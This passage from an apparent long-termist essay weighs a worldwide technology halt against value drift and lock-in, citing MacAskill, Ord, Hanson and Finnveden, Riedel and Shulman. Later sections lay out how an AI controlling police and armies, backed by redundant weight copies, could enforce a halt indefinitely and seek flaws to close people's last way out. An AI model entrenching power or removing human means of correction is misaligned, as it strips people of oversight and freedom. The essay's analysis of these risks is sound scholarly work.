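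Whoever decides when to end the halt may also use the wrong background risk, μ. In the example where the launch risk falls by 10% a year, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, perhaps in a war that humanity would survive, would resume when the launch risk was still nearly 9%. That is about nine times the level at which resuming would be best for humanity if the background risk were 0.1%.

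### What centuries of waiting do to values

Some philosophers favor a long delay largely because it would give humanity time to think. Ord has argued that once humanity is reasonably safe, it should undertake a "long reflection" to work out what it wants before starting ambitious projects it cannot undo. MacAskill has suggested that this reflection might take a million years. Settling space could be one of those projects. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever claimed them first might keep them indefinitely. If the first settlers had bad values, it could be impossible to correct the damage later.

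Better values could easily make up for the 0.02% of the galaxies that a million years of reflection would lose. The danger of waiting is a far bigger obstacle. At a combined risk of 0.2% a year, a century of reflection has to make the future 22% better to break even, and a million-year reflection has practically no chance of finishing. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million, which is lower than the tightest bound on natural risk. This is a good reason to put safety before reflection, as Ord does. Reflection also doesn't require halting all progress, so people could keep improving medicine while they put off settling the stars.

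In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central authority strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. MacAskill's reason is that cultures already compete, and the winners may be those best at entrenching themselves, whatever the merit of their values. That worry is reasonable, but an authority able to stop everyone else from changing the world would also be well placed to entrench itself. A worldwide freeze would need something like this authority from its first day.

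Freezing technology might make entrenchment easier in another way. New inventions have often upset existing power structures, and the Forethought essay predicts more stability once there is nothing left to invent. A freeze would bring some of that stability early by removing one threat to whoever held power when it began.

Values could also drift without anybody controlling them. Barnett raises this possibility to challenge Bostrom's assumption that a civilisation setting out after a very long delay would be as good as one setting out now. He asks why people should worry so much about giving AI the right values if thousands of years of cultural and biological evolution would do no harm to human ones. Anyone who thinks human values are fragile should expect a long wait to damage them too. If drift removed 1% of the future's value in a century, that would be 500,000 times the loss from receding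 galaxies over the same period.

But drift can also be an improvement. Slavery was legal in much of the world three centuries ago, and few people now would want the governments of that time to have fixed humanity's values before sending out the first ships. People should fear drift if they think today's values are nearly right, but welcome at least some of it if they think those values contain errors as serious as slavery. Ord hopes for change that comes from argument and evidence. A freeze would give people time for this, but they might use it for something else.

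### Why an AI could keep a halt going

Human regimes end because rulers die, their heirs want different things, soldiers stop obeying, leaders make mistakes, or foreigners invade. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these weaknesses and preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time.

In the scenario the Forethought essay describes, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI that understands it and aims to enforce it. The AI takes charge of the police and army, or all the robots that do this work obey the constitution directly. The rulers store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places. Now and then they reload an original copy to check that the AIs in charge have not drifted from the goal as they learned. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts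 of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. To enforce stagnation, the constitution might need little more than a ban on new technology and a duty to keep people alive.

Copies are very good protection against accidents. Suppose the AI keeps ten of them, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in any year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰, and as long as one survives, the AI can use it to replace the others. Error-correcting codes guard against small changes in the same way. No human institution has comparable protection, because every generation has to learn the institution's values and may not accept them.

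The people under such a regime would also have little to bargain with. A human dictator needs farmers, engineers and soldiers, who can refuse to work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people have leverage over an AI only if they control something it can't get elsewhere. An AI that runs its own power stations and factories needs nothing from people, so a general strike would achieve nothing. The paper recommends binding AI to its later obligations while humans can still stop it from becoming stronger and more self-sufficient. The end date of a timed AI halt therefore has to be secure before the AI takes control, since nobody could add one later.

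A halt enforced by an AI might end when a successor replaces that AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee to other countries that its AI won't help to trample on them. Such a guarantee is of little use if the system it covers helps to build another without it, so each generation would have to refuse to create a successor that lacked the guarantee. Developers already find it hard to steer one system reliably, and steering a long line of them would presumably be harder. An AI that has halted progress everywhere partly avoids this problem because it has no rivals to keep up with, so it can replace its worn-out machines and run the same program indefinitely.

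A regime can build up all this security after it takes power. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how a short period of entrenchment can turn into a long one. A world government that is secure for ten years may use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has a 35% chance of still being in power after ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If it instead had a 10% chance of falling in every decade, it would have almost no chance of lasting even 1,000 years. To have a chance of lasting forever, it must also keep reducing its risk of falling from one period to the next.

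A human freeze could also turn into an AI-enforced stagnation without anyone planning it, and λ should include the chance of that. If the freeze begins after capable AI exists, its inspectors will probably want to use that AI to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI could process enough data to help authoritarian governments identify dissenters, and that regimes could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from human ones.

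Researchers define "lock-in" differently. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how it could come about, applies the word to any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, so a 300-year freeze would count even if it ended on time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a feature locked in once most of the uncertainty about its long-run outcome has gone. On that definition, a halt that people could lift but almost certainly never will is also locked in. This fits the total view, which assigns no value to an ability that nobody uses.

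### What could still undo it

Storing a goal perfectly doesn't guarantee that the AI will pursue it well. Identical copies share the same flaws, so a situation that confuses one will confuse them all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the example of an AI whose values are locked in before anyone realises that higher consumption raises existential risk. The AI may then underestimate the risk and take no measures against it. A flaw like this makes the regime less durable, but it may end the halt by killing the people who live under it.

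Even a breakdown that kills nobody at first might not set people free. After a thousand years in the AI's care, they might not know how to run a farm or a power station, and many could starve when the machines stopped. Only breakdowns that people survive and can recover from count towards x. A human freeze is much better in this respect, because the people living under it would still run everything themselves.

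The regime could also end peacefully. MacAskill notes that values can include instructions for their own revision, so the constitution might tell the AI to reconsider the halt under certain conditions. A dictator controlling the AI might also give up power. Either could free people from the halt, though they couldn't lift it themselves. Hanson expects any power that dominates the Earth to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so in his view "forever just isn't at issue here". But the aliens might have no interest in freeing the humans, and would probably have taken many of the stars by then.

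How much these possibilities help depends on what else could happen to the regime first. Suppose the AI eliminates every human-made danger, the yearly chance of a natural catastrophe is one in 870,000, and the yearly chance of a breakdown that frees people is one in 100,000. If nothing else can happen, the exit probability is 90%, higher than the 83% in the first example of a human freeze. The wait would average about 90,000 years, and the galaxies lost during it would account for only about 0.002% of the future's value. On the total view, a very safe AI regime with a tiny flaw could therefore be better than a freeze that people can lift.

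If the AI has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of finding the flaw and closing the last way out, the probability that the halt ends falls from 90% to 9%. An AI whose goal is to maintain the halt would have strong reason to look for such flaws, and it might continue its own research even if it forbade people to do any.
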